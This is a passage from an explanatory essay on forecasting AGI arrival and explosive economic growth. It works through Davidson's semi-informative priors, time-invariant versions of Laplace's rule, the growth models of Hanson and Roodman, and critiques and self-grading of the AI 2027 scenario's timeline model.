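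| First-trial probability | AGI in the first 10 years | AGI in the first 100 years | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 99% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 0.5% |

This also means the choice of time unit hardly matters. A forecaster who thinks AGI had a 25% chance in its first century can choose a monthly or yearly p that gives that figure, and the later forecasts will be almost identical either way.

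In the table, with p at 1/300, 64 failed years lower the yearly chance only to 1/364, because someone who expected a long wait is not surprised by a fairly long one. So decades of failed attempts are weak evidence that AGI must be far off. A forecast of 1% by 2036 requires believing that AGI was extremely hard to begin with.

The choice of v matters less. Suppose a forecaster starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and sees 50 failures. With one virtual success (v = 1), her chance falls to 1/150. With 0.1, it falls to 1/600, which is an overreaction. With ten, it falls only to 1/105. Davidson thought values between 0.5 and 1 gave reasonable updates. Lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces his estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%.

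Statisticians often add half a virtual success and half a virtual failure to the data, a choice called the Jeffreys prior. This prior reproduces Freitas-Groff's estimates for inventions. Laplace's rule would roughly double them, so the choice between these two standard priors can greatly change estimates for events that have never happened.

### Where the 1/300 came from

A first-trial probability needs evidence from somewhere, and Davidson took his from four reference classes. He thought all four arguments were fairly weak.

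He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median wait of 75 years. Because the list left out failures, he cut the implied chance to 25% within a century, which gives 1/300. His optimistic reading was 50% within fifty years, or 1/50, and he thought anything below 1/3,000 would be hard to defend.

Developments that transformed work and society are much rarer. Davidson assumed that history contained two, and gave more weight to years with more technological progress. On these assumptions, the yearly chance of AGI is at most about 1/130, since AGI can't be more likely than a transformative technology of any kind.

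Davidson set another upper limit on p by applying the method to other technologies. If scientists in 2020 were pursuing ten technologies as important as AGI, and each had a high chance of success each year, the world should expect several such revolutions every few decades. Davidson found this hard to believe, so he kept p below 1/100, though he put little trust in the exact number.

The best data came from a study of notable mathematical conjectures, which found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. These data were also the least relevant, since proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

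Davidson ended with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a best guess of 1/300. He didn't use a formula to combine the classes, and said a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the method, treats the reference classes as its most important part. The repair therefore still leaves the problem of choosing reference classes, but it is an improvement on 1/2, which no reference class supports.

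### Counting work instead of years

A year in which ten people work on AI is presumably a smaller step towards AGI than a year in which 100,000 do. Davidson therefore tried other definitions of a trial, including a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He used percentages because he did not know even roughly how much research AGI would take, and because new ideas tend to become harder to find as a field grows.

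The total number of American researchers had grown by about 4.3% a year since 1930, and Davidson assumed that his calendar-year estimate was right for a field growing at that rate. Judging by its published papers, AI was growing at about 11% a year, which produces roughly two and a half times as many 1% steps. The 64 years up to 2020 therefore count as about 159 years of 4.3% growth, and the next 16 count as about 40. With p still at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth lowers the estimate by adding past failures and raises it by adding future attempts, and here the second effect is larger.

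Davidson also tried counting 1% increases in the computation used to train the largest AI system. To compare computation with research, he used an OpenAI analysis of programs that recognise images. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, which is equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computation. Total research on AI had roughly doubled over the same period. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation, so each doubling of computation counts as about 3.3 ordinary years.

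The amount of computing doubled about 59 times between what one dollar bought in 1956 and what was used to train GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold by 2036 and the largest training run cost $100 million, there would be 11 more doublings, and the chance of AGI by then would be 7%. If the largest run cost $100 billion, the chance would be 12 or 13%.

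Davidson averaged these figures with three others, based on the computation a brain performs in a lifetime or the computation evolution performed in producing a brain. For two of the three, he started counting failures only once AI systems used enough computation to run and test something like a brain. That happened so recently that there are hardly any failures to learn from. His overall figure for computation was 15%.

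### The 2021 results

Davidson combined these rules, giving 30% of his initial weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. He then adjusted the weights according to how well each rule had predicted the failures up to 2020.

The adjustment applies Bayes' rule, which shifts weight away from the rules that made early success more likely. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to rules with yearly first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. Under these rules, the chance of 64 years of failure was 12%, 61% and 94% respectively. Updating on those failures changes the weights to 7%, 36% and 56%, and the combined forecast for 2036 is 5.4%. With equal weights, it would have been 9.5%.

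It also has the odd result that, under Laplace's rule, the forecaster can end up with a higher probability of AGI in 2020 by starting with a lower one in 1956. If she gives 20% to "AGI is impossible" and 80% to Laplace's rule, the long failure is so unlikely under the rule that "impossible" ends up with over 90%, and AGI by 2036 gets less than 2%. If she replaces the rule's starting probability of 1/2 with 1/100, "impossible" only rises to 29%, and AGI by 2036 gets 6.3%.

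| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (yearly) | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

These figures date from 2021, and even then Davidson did not offer them as his full opinion. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned from one letter a year only how much research and computation had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving, any estimate of how much work remained, and the opinions of AI researchers. AI researchers surveyed at the time gave higher probabilities than he did. He called the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses some background knowledge and leaves the rest for later updates.

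### Getting rid of the unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, wanted a quicker method that still did not depend on the unit of time. They imagined a region where seismologists have recorded no earthquake for ten years. If the decade is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. If each year is a trial, the chance is 11/21, or 52%. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 50%.

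The general result is simple. If nothing has happened for a time T, the chance that nothing happens for a further time t is:

1 / (1 + t/T) = T / (T + t)

For AGI, this gives a 64/(64 + 16), or 80%, chance that it will not arrive by 2036, compared with 65/81 from Laplace's yearly version. Both put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 20%.

If the event has happened S times in a period chosen beforehand, the chance that it will not happen again in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T) raised to the power S + 1. If the forecaster starts the clock at the first recorded event, the power is S, because she has already used that event to choose the period and can't also count it as evidence. Chile had an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more about seven years before Sevilla and Erdil wrote. Using only that date, the chance of another in the seven and a half years before 2030 is 52%. Using the last three dates,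 it is 62%, while Laplace's rule applied to months gives 76%. Using the last 14, the two methods nearly agree, at 56% and about 60%.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula, T/(T + t), by assuming that an observer sees a thing at a random moment in its lifetime. The thing will last at least another t only if no more than T/(T + t) of its lifetime has passed, and at a random moment the probability of that is T/(T + t). Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His rule gives a 50% chance that it would stand for another eight years and a 29% chance that it would stand for another 20, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

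Gott's assumption is related to the random draw behind the doomsday argument and is open to similar objections. A commenter called avturchin objected under Davidson's post that people who ask when AGI will come are not spread evenly over the years from the first idea of AI to its arrival. If their number grows exponentially until AGI appears, half of them live within the last doubling, so a typical one should expect AGI much sooner than Gott's rule suggests.

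The time-invariant version no longer depends on units, but it is still overconfident, like Laplace's rule. One year into a project, it gives a 10/11 (91%) chance of success in the next ten years. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the wait so far is much shorter than the forecast period, and they prefer Davidson's approach when reference classes are available.

### No first trial and no constant chance

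A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that AI research has no clear-cut first trial, let alone a sensible probability for it, and called the resulting prior useless. The objection is fair if a forecaster has to imagine what might have happened in 1957. She can instead choose p by asking how likely success was in the first fifty or hundred years, as Davidson mostly did. That is still a judgment, but other technologies offer some comparison for a period of that length.

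The start date is a related difficulty, and MacAskill had raised it against Ord. 1956 is natural, but so is 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, or about 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. Philosophers began trying to write reasoning as symbols around 1650, and people have wanted to hand over their work since society began. The chance of AGI by 2036 depends on the choice as follows:

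| Start of counting | Laplace | p = 1/100 | p = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43% | 12% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 1945 | 17% | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| 1650 | 4% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 5000 BC | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A low first-trial probability makes the start date much less important, unless that date is ancient. Even the last row is misleading, because far less technological progress happened in 3000 BC than happens in a year today. Davidson weighted each year by estimates of that progress and found that the years from 5000 BC to 1956 amounted to about 139 modern ones. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance by 2036 is then 3.1%.

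A more serious objection is that the yearly chance can't have been constant. AGI probably needs several separate advances, so it was less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson tested this by splitting AGI into independent parts, each with its own beta prior, while keeping the chance of success in the first century at 25%. The figure for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with 100, because the split moves probability from the early years to later ones.

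But this holds only if the forecaster has no idea how many parts remain. Suppose she knows that three are unsolved after 64 years, and applies Laplace's rule to each. The chance that all three are solved by 2036 is 20% cubed, or 0.8%. She would get the same 0.8% if there had originally been 1,000 parts and researchers had solved 997, because the calculation treats the parts as independent and ignores the successes. That result is absurd, and it comes from the same error that Yudkowsky found in arguments with many stages. Still, the example shows that information about what remains to be done can outweigh everything in the prior.

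Sempere suspected Davidson of counting the failures twice. The 65 years without AGI are one reason to call it "highly ambitious" and so choose a low p, and the method then uses the same years to lower the forecast again. Davidson answered that automating nearly all work would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, but he accepted that knowing the outcome might have made his range too low. Since nobody choosing p in 2021 can forget what has happened since 1956, a better check would be to run the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter. Davidson suggested this but had not done it.

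### When to use such a prior, and when to drop it

This kind of prior suits events whose approach can't be observed in stages. If progress can be measured, as with the number of transistors on a chip, it is better to extrapolate from the measurements. If the event would have obvious warning signs, as a large settlement on Mars would, their absence rules out the event in the near future, and the forecaster should apply the rule to the first sign instead. Davidson also advises against his method when the event will almost certainly happen by some date, because beta priors always give some probability to much later dates.

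The plain T/(T + t) is reasonable when the wait has already been much longer than anyone would have guessed at the start, because the length of the wait is then most of the relevant evidence. It is a poor guide to anything young. For example, we know from other buildings that one finished a month ago will probably not fall down next month.

Specific evidence should usually replace the prior quickly, because the prior contains so little information. With p at 1/300, the odds of AGI within 16 years were 16 to 299 in 1956 and 16 to 363 in 2020. One piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would cancel the effect of all 64 years without AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system passes a test in 2021 that it would have a 50% chance of passing if AGI were coming by 2036, and a 5% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds become 160 to 363 and the probability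 rises from 4% to 31%.

Evidence can also lower the estimate. In 2021 a forecaster could look at the AI systems of the day and decide that none would become AGI within five years. Ruling out AGI by 2025 lowered Davidson's central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

Rerunning the simple yearly rule at the end of 2026, with 70 failures and ten years to go, gives 10/379, or 2.6%. This is lower than the 4.2% from 2020 because the rule counts six more years without AGI but not what AI systems learned to do in those years. Current forecasts of AGI have to start from those abilities. A forecaster who combines them with a prior should check what the prior already includes. The 15% based on computation already includes the expected growth in computation, so a forecaster who starts there should update only on growth that differs from the forecast and on what the resulting systems can do.

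## Deciding which trend counts as business as usual

A forecaster who can measure progress can extend the trend instead of counting failures. Most histories contain several trends, so her forecast depends on which one she expects to continue. She has to make this choice even though extending a trend feels cautious, because it assumes that nothing unusual will happen.

### Four ways for nothing to change

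Suppose a country's output is 100 and is growing by 3 a year. One forecaster expects output to stay at 100. Another expects the country to keep adding 3 every year, and a third expects it to keep growing by 3% a year. A fourth has noticed that the growth rate has always risen in proportion to output, so that whenever output doubled, the growth rate doubled too. If that relationship continues, output after t years is:

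100 / (1 − 0.03t)

| What stays the same | After 20 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Yearly increase | 160 | 190 | 250 |
| Growth rate | 181 | 243 | 438 |
| Link between growth rate and output | 250 | 1,000 | Infinite from year 33 |

Infinite output is impossible, so the fourth pattern has to break eventually. But it could hold for 30 years first, and by then the country would be growing at 30% a year.

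All four patterns have some support. For most of human history, output hardly changed within a lifetime. Growth theory usually assumes a constant rate, but *Is Growth Additive* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts. Nielsen's *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) finds the fourth pattern in world output from AD 1000 to about 1955, when growth shifted to a slower, roughly exponential path.

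### Growth in steps

Hanson's prediction that the economy could soon double every week or two comes from a model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998). The model divides the past two million years into long periods, each with its own constant growth rate. In the 2000 revision, world output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and it is approaching a doubling every 6.3 years under industry. For the time before humans, Hanson used the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years. Growth in each new period was between about 140 and 250 times as fast as in the one before. If the next speed-up matches one of those three, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

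The narrow range depends on how Hanson divided history. He also tried a simpler formula with an extra period between farming and industry, which fit almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. With that formula, the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Doubling every four years means growth of 19% a year, which would not count as explosive.

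Hanson tested both formulas on data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the actual growth was 37-fold. The one he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry too late. He concluded that the model was less reliable about dates than about growth rates. Its dates for the next transition are hard to use. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the transition would have come in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions give dates between 2067 and 2120. In a later version, Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" a much faster period within a century.

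### Growth that keeps speeding up

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replaced the steps with a smooth curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which also explains why growth might speed up. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it doubles everything except technology, it has two copies of the old economy and twice the output. If it also doubles technology, both copies become twice as productive, because any number of factories can use the same idea, so output rises to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest. By the same rules, it triples all four inputs in the next generation, and output rises to 36.

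Standard models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy, so their steady growth follows directly from that assumption.

In the technical version, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted an equation with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Without the shocks and a small adjustment term, it is:

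growth rate = s × output^0.55

Here s is a constant. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, a smaller increase than in the fourth row of the table but still enough to make output infinite. The median date for infinite output is 2047. The median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Karnofsky summarised this as explosive growth "by 2043–2065", which covers only the part of the range from the median onward.

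Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation stops working at some point, and that the economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that production depletes, output shot up and then collapsed.

Most of the historical figures lie near the middle of the range the equation predicts, but two periods fit badly. When Roodman forecast each date using only earlier data, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and since 1990 it has been between the 20th and 30th percentiles.

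The equation's recent misses greatly affect the predicted date of explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, notes that the equation's median growth rate for 2020 was 7%, while the world economy was growing at about 3%. The equation takes roughly 20 years to reach 30% growth from 7%, but roughly 55 years from 3%. Davidson built a version that starts from actual recent growth. Its median date for explosive growth is 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870.

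Roodman calls his extrapolation an outside view and the expectation of steady growth an inside view, but someone who started with twentieth-century data could easily swap the labels.

An earlier extrapolation of this kind failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of world population and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were probably joking about the date, but the curve fitted the past well. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

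### Why the acceleration stopped

Davidson thinks the failed population forecast helps explain what happened to economic growth. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in the richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. More output then made people richer instead of increasing their number, which broke the loop.

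If AI systems could replace workers in research and production, the economy could again turn extra output into extra workers, by building more AI systems. Davidson finds that many standard growth models then predict explosive growth, even after accounting for new ideas getting harder to find.

One objection is that a few tasks might resist automation. If machines make bread and cheese instantly but a person still has to assemble each sandwich, output is limited by how fast the person works. Davidson accepts that this could prevent explosive growth, though growth might still be very fast before such tasks limited it. He gives at least a 30% chance that good enough AI will arrive in time and at least a one-in-three chance that explosive growth will follow, which makes the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at least 10%. In an appendix, he gives his actual estimate of that chance as about 30%.

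The theory also depends on how the economy grew before 1880, and the evidence for that is poor. Estimates of output before about 1800 are mostly estimates of population multiplied by a subsistence income. Even Hanson, in *Testing My Growth Model*, calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". When Roodman moved all his figures to the lower and then the upper ends of their likely ranges, his projected date shifted from 2047 only to 2050 or 2043. But this test doesn't show whether growth sped up smoothly. Davidson thinks the true growth rate could have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to 1600. If so, growth may have stepped up once, slowly, between 1500 and 1900, as Garfinkel has proposed, and there would be no long acceleration to resume.

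The best evidence for the loop is the economist Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions, which does not rely on ancient output figures. The regions, from Eurasia down to Flinders Island near Tasmania, had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BC. By 1500, they ranked in the same order by technology as they had by starting population, as the theory predicts. With only five regions, other explanations are possible, such as differences in climate or in the animals available to farm.

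### Why steady growth cannot be permanent

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, draws two charts from the same data. The one that starts in 1950 shows a straight line of steady growth, and the one that starts in 5000 BC shows a line that turns almost vertical near the end. He argues that growth of even 2% a year has to stop fairly soon by the standards of history. At that rate the economy doubles about every 35 years, so in 8,200 years it would double about 234 times:

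1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Karnofsky calculates that the galaxy contains at most about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms by dividing a high estimate of its mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom. Getting beyond the galaxy within 8,200 years would require traveling far faster than light, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's.

*More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* addresses the objection that people could go on improving their lives without using more material. Karnofsky had already granted that such an economy is imaginable, but said it would require more change than all of history so far. Anyone who makes this objection is therefore no longer predicting an ordinary future.

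Karnofsky reports in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now* that other readers told him to call them in a few thousand years. They have a point. Growth of 2% a year from 2026 to 2100 would make the economy only about 4.3 times as large, far below the limit. The argument rules out steady growth as the default for the year 10,000, but it provides almost no evidence about this century.

### The case for steady or slower growth

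The best evidence for steady growth this century comes from the richest countries. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, despite electrification, two world wars and the arrival of computers. These data are also much better than any from the Middle Ages. Growth in world output kept speeding up for longer, but in recent decades that was largely because poorer countries were catching up, which they can only do once.

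In *The future of growth* (2017), the writer Magnus Vinding suggests that the world economy's fastest growth may already be over. He accepts that physical limits will eventually bring growth close to zero. If energy use rose by 2.3% a year, for example, people would need the sun's entire output in about 1,350 years. The world economy grew by about 6% a year in 1965 and has since doubled three times, yet it now grows by only about 3%. Earlier in history, growth was nearly always faster after three doublings. Vinding thinks the chance that growth has peaked is too large to ignore, though he doesn't claim that it probably has, and he still takes Hanson's scenario of much faster growth seriously.

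Expert opinion also favours steady growth. In the survey Davidson relied on, experts expected output per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100. All of them were at least 90% sure that the average would stay below 5%. But the organisers had more or less chosen the trend for them by giving them growth figures only for 1900 to 2000 and a warm-up question about recent American growth. The organisers also did not ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. The survey is good evidence that these experts did not expect explosive growth, but weak evidence that they had considered and rejected it.

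### Two trends in AI progress

Forecasters recently had to make the same choice about AI. AI systems began improving faster around 2024, but in early 2025 it was not clear whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to its earlier pace. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, often picked a number halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, and many of his forecasts were too slow (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

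In August 2025, for example, he predicted that AI systems would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. They had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems can now complete tasks that take a person one hour. If task length doubles every eight months, as on the older trend, it will reach eight hours in two years. If it doubles every four months, as on the newer trend, it will reach 64. A forecaster who compromises on a doubling time of six months predicts 16 hours, which is too high by a factor of two if the older trend returns and too low by a factor of four if the newer one continues.

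The compromise limits her largest possible error, so it is reasonable if she has to give one number. A narrow range around 16 hours would be a mistake, since neither trend leads there. She would do better to give each trend a probability and keep both forecasts. After eight months, one predicts two hours and the other four, so she would soon have evidence about which to trust.

Todd also misjudged what stays the same in a trend, because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects another two-point gain from 10% would predict 12% instead of 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

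Other forecasters also moved towards the faster trend. The research organisation METR measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI systems fail too often. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of this measure's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. They did so partly because new models had stayed on the faster trend, and partly because METR's revised test showed faster growth.

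The faster trend is not always the better forecast. Von Foerster's curve was the fast option in 1960, and a forecaster who had averaged it with something slower would still have overestimated population growth. A fast trend in one measure also doesn't imply a fast trend in another. Todd, for example, correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on total output or employment by now.

### Choosing between trends

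A forecaster can start by fitting the trend to several periods. When Davidson fitted Roodman's equation to data that began later, the predicted date of explosive growth moved later too. The estimated chance of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above 50% if the data began in 1300 or earlier. Recent data deserve more weight in near forecasts than in distant ones, but that doesn't tell us how much weight to give each period when forecasting a date like 2100. A forecaster should therefore report how much the forecast changes with the period used.

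She also needs to know what has kept the trend going and whether that will continue. Todd's March 2025 article did this well for AI. It identified four sources of progress, including larger training runs and better tools for AI agents, and argued that all four would last until 2028, which so far they have. Steady economic growth is harder to explain. Over about 80 years, the number of researchers grew exponentially while output per person grew at a constant rate, which suggests that each further gain took more research. Population growth is slowing, so without AI the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too. Davidson therefore expects economic growth to slow unless AI takes over much of the work, and anyone who predicts another century of 2% growth has to explain where the extra research will come from.

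Known limits matter if the trend will reach them before the forecast date. The number of atoms in the galaxy is irrelevant to a forecast for 2100. A test score of 94% is so close to 100% that the forecaster should switch to a harder test, even if she expects AI to improve as fast as before.

Past breaks give some idea of how long a trend might last. World output rose only 1.7-fold between 200 BC and AD 1000 and not at all between 1200 and 1400, yet faster growth followed both pauses. The slowdown since 1970 is shorter than either, but output has grown more than fivefold during it. It looks like another pause if we measure it in years, but more like a lasting change if we measure it by how much the economy has grown.

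The T/(T + t) rule gives a rough probability that the steady trend will continue. Growth per person in the leading economies has been steady since about 1900, or 126 years. The chance that it stays steady for the 74 years to 2100 is then 126/(126 + 74), or 63%. The remaining 37% includes both a lasting slowdown and an explosion, and the rule doesn't give separate probabilities for them.

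## Comparing scenarios by what each one predicts

Steady growth has a 37% chance of ending before 2100, in either a slowdown or an explosion. A forecaster can divide that 37% between the two by asking what each implies about the next few months or years. A scenario in which AI does most of the work by 2035 usually requires particular events in 2027, and people will soon know whether those events happened.

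A forecaster should write down how probable each possible result is under every scenario before she looks at what happened. If she looks first, she can nearly always convince herself that her favourite scenario implied the result.

### Three scenarios and two indicators

In this invented example, a forecaster gives equal probability to three scenarios. In "takeoff", AI soon automates AI research and progress speeds up sharply. In "gradual change", AI keeps improving but takes decades to spread through the economy. In "plateau", today's methods stop producing better systems. She picks two indicators for the coming year: whether the length of software task that AI can complete at least quadruples, and whether American productivity (output per hour of work) rises by more than 4%. By the end of the year, task length has quadrupled but productivity has not risen by more than 4%.

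| Scenario | Start | Chance that task length quadruples | Updated | Chance of no productivity jump | Updated again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 33% | 80% | 62% | 60% | 51% |
| Gradual change | 33% | 40% | 31% | 90% | 39% |
| Plateau | 33% | 10% | 8% | 95% | 10% |

Because the scenarios started with equal probabilities, the first update only requires dividing the chance of the evidence under each scenario by the total. For takeoff, that is 80/(80 + 40 + 10), or 62%. For the second update, she multiplies the new probabilities by each scenario's chance of no productivity jump and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Takeoff's probability falls somewhat because it was the scenario most likely to produce a jump.

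Suppose she had replaced the productivity figure with another test of software tasks, run by a different organisation. Taken alone, a quadrupling on this test is also 80%, 40% and 10% likely under the three scenarios, and the test does show one. If she treats the two tests as independent, the weights become 0.8², 0.4² and 0.1², and the probability of takeoff rises to 79%. But both tests measure nearly the same ability in the same AI systems, so they will probably agree whichever scenario is true. Suppose that, once one test has shown a quadrupling, the chance that the other does too is 95% under takeoff, 90% under gradual change and 80% under plateau. The probability of takeoff is then 63%, hardly more than after one test. For each new indicator, she has to estimate how likely the result was under each scenario, given the results she has already counted.

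### What kind of claim AI 2027 made

Few people have written a scenario about advanced AI detailed enough to check this way. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own programming and research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and one in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues called it their best guess and wanted its predictions to be concrete enough for people to judge years later who had been right.

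The year in the title was their mode, the most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. A mode can easily come before a median. For example, if the chances of AGI arriving in 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030 are 20%, 15%, 12% and 10%, with the rest spread over later decades, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2030.

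If one forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a rival gave it 1%, they thought a year without AGI was 80% and 99% likely, respectively. If 2027 passed without AGI, the likelihood ratio in the rival's favour would be 99/80, or about 1.2. The headline date is therefore a poor test, and the smaller predictions along the way matter more.

### A curve that reaches infinity from any starting point

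The story drew on a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model started from METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, which was then 15 minutes. It extended the trend in task length to a threshold that Lifland set at ten years, then allowed for AI speeding up the research.

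titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to one of the curves the model used. Task length first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is therefore finite:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

So the curve reaches infinity in under four years, whether the starting task length is 15 minutes or a nanosecond. When a Reddit user changed the starting length to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal, a computational physicist, also criticized the modellers for setting the 10% figure without explaining it or allowing for any uncertainty about it.

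In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the modellers admitted several mistakes and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting the mistakes and making the suggested improvements moved the median under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. But the modellers still defended the idea that doubling times shrink, and thought they should have given it more than the original 45% weight. They argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite task length, which progress can reach in finite time only if the doublings speed up.

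That argument is sound, but it implies only that the curve must bend upward at some point if such an AI ever arrives. It doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure. titotal showed that many different curves fit the past data, and the modellers agreed. The past data can't show which curve is right because the modellers had already used them to build the forecast, and a scenario doesn't become more credible by matching evidence it was adjusted to fit.

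One remedy is to hold some data back. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to earlier results and compared how well each predicted later results left out of the fit. On three of four measures of AI ability, this gave strong evidence that progress had recently sped up. This test is fairer than checking which curve passes through the most points, though the curve that best predicts a few held-out months could still fail over years.

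### How the authors graded their first year

By early 2026 there were new data that nobody could have used in writing the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, measured how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, so that 100% means reality kept up and 50% means it moved half as fast. Their overall figure was about 65%. The individual results varied a lot:

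| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 take about 32 months, and the scenario's climactic year, 2027, runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75%. The same arithmetic then puts the climactic year between August 2027 and December 2028. A comparison in August gave a pace of 70 to 90%.

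Authors who grade their own predictions must make choices that affect the score. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category and got 58 to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75 or 84%, so they chose the less flattering method. On task length, they reported 104% of the predicted pace against a typical run of their model, but only 66% against the curve they had published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 had only the published curve, so 66% is the fairer grade for their public prediction.

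The verbal predictions were easier to grade generously than the numerical ones. In the scenario, AI agents in 2025 would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and many companies would still find uses for them. That description would probably have fit almost any likely 2025. Coding agents would also take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack. The authors did not see especially heavy use of that kind, but thought the "spirit" of the prediction was correct. They published a spreadsheet of all the numerical predictions and outcomes, so outsiders can check those, but an independent grader with rules written in 2025 would have been better.

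A good grade on a forecast also doesn't show which scenario is more likely. If the forecaster's takeoff and gradual-change scenarios both gave OpenAI's revenue a 70% chance of passing $18 billion, the correct prediction isn't evidence for one scenario over the other.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

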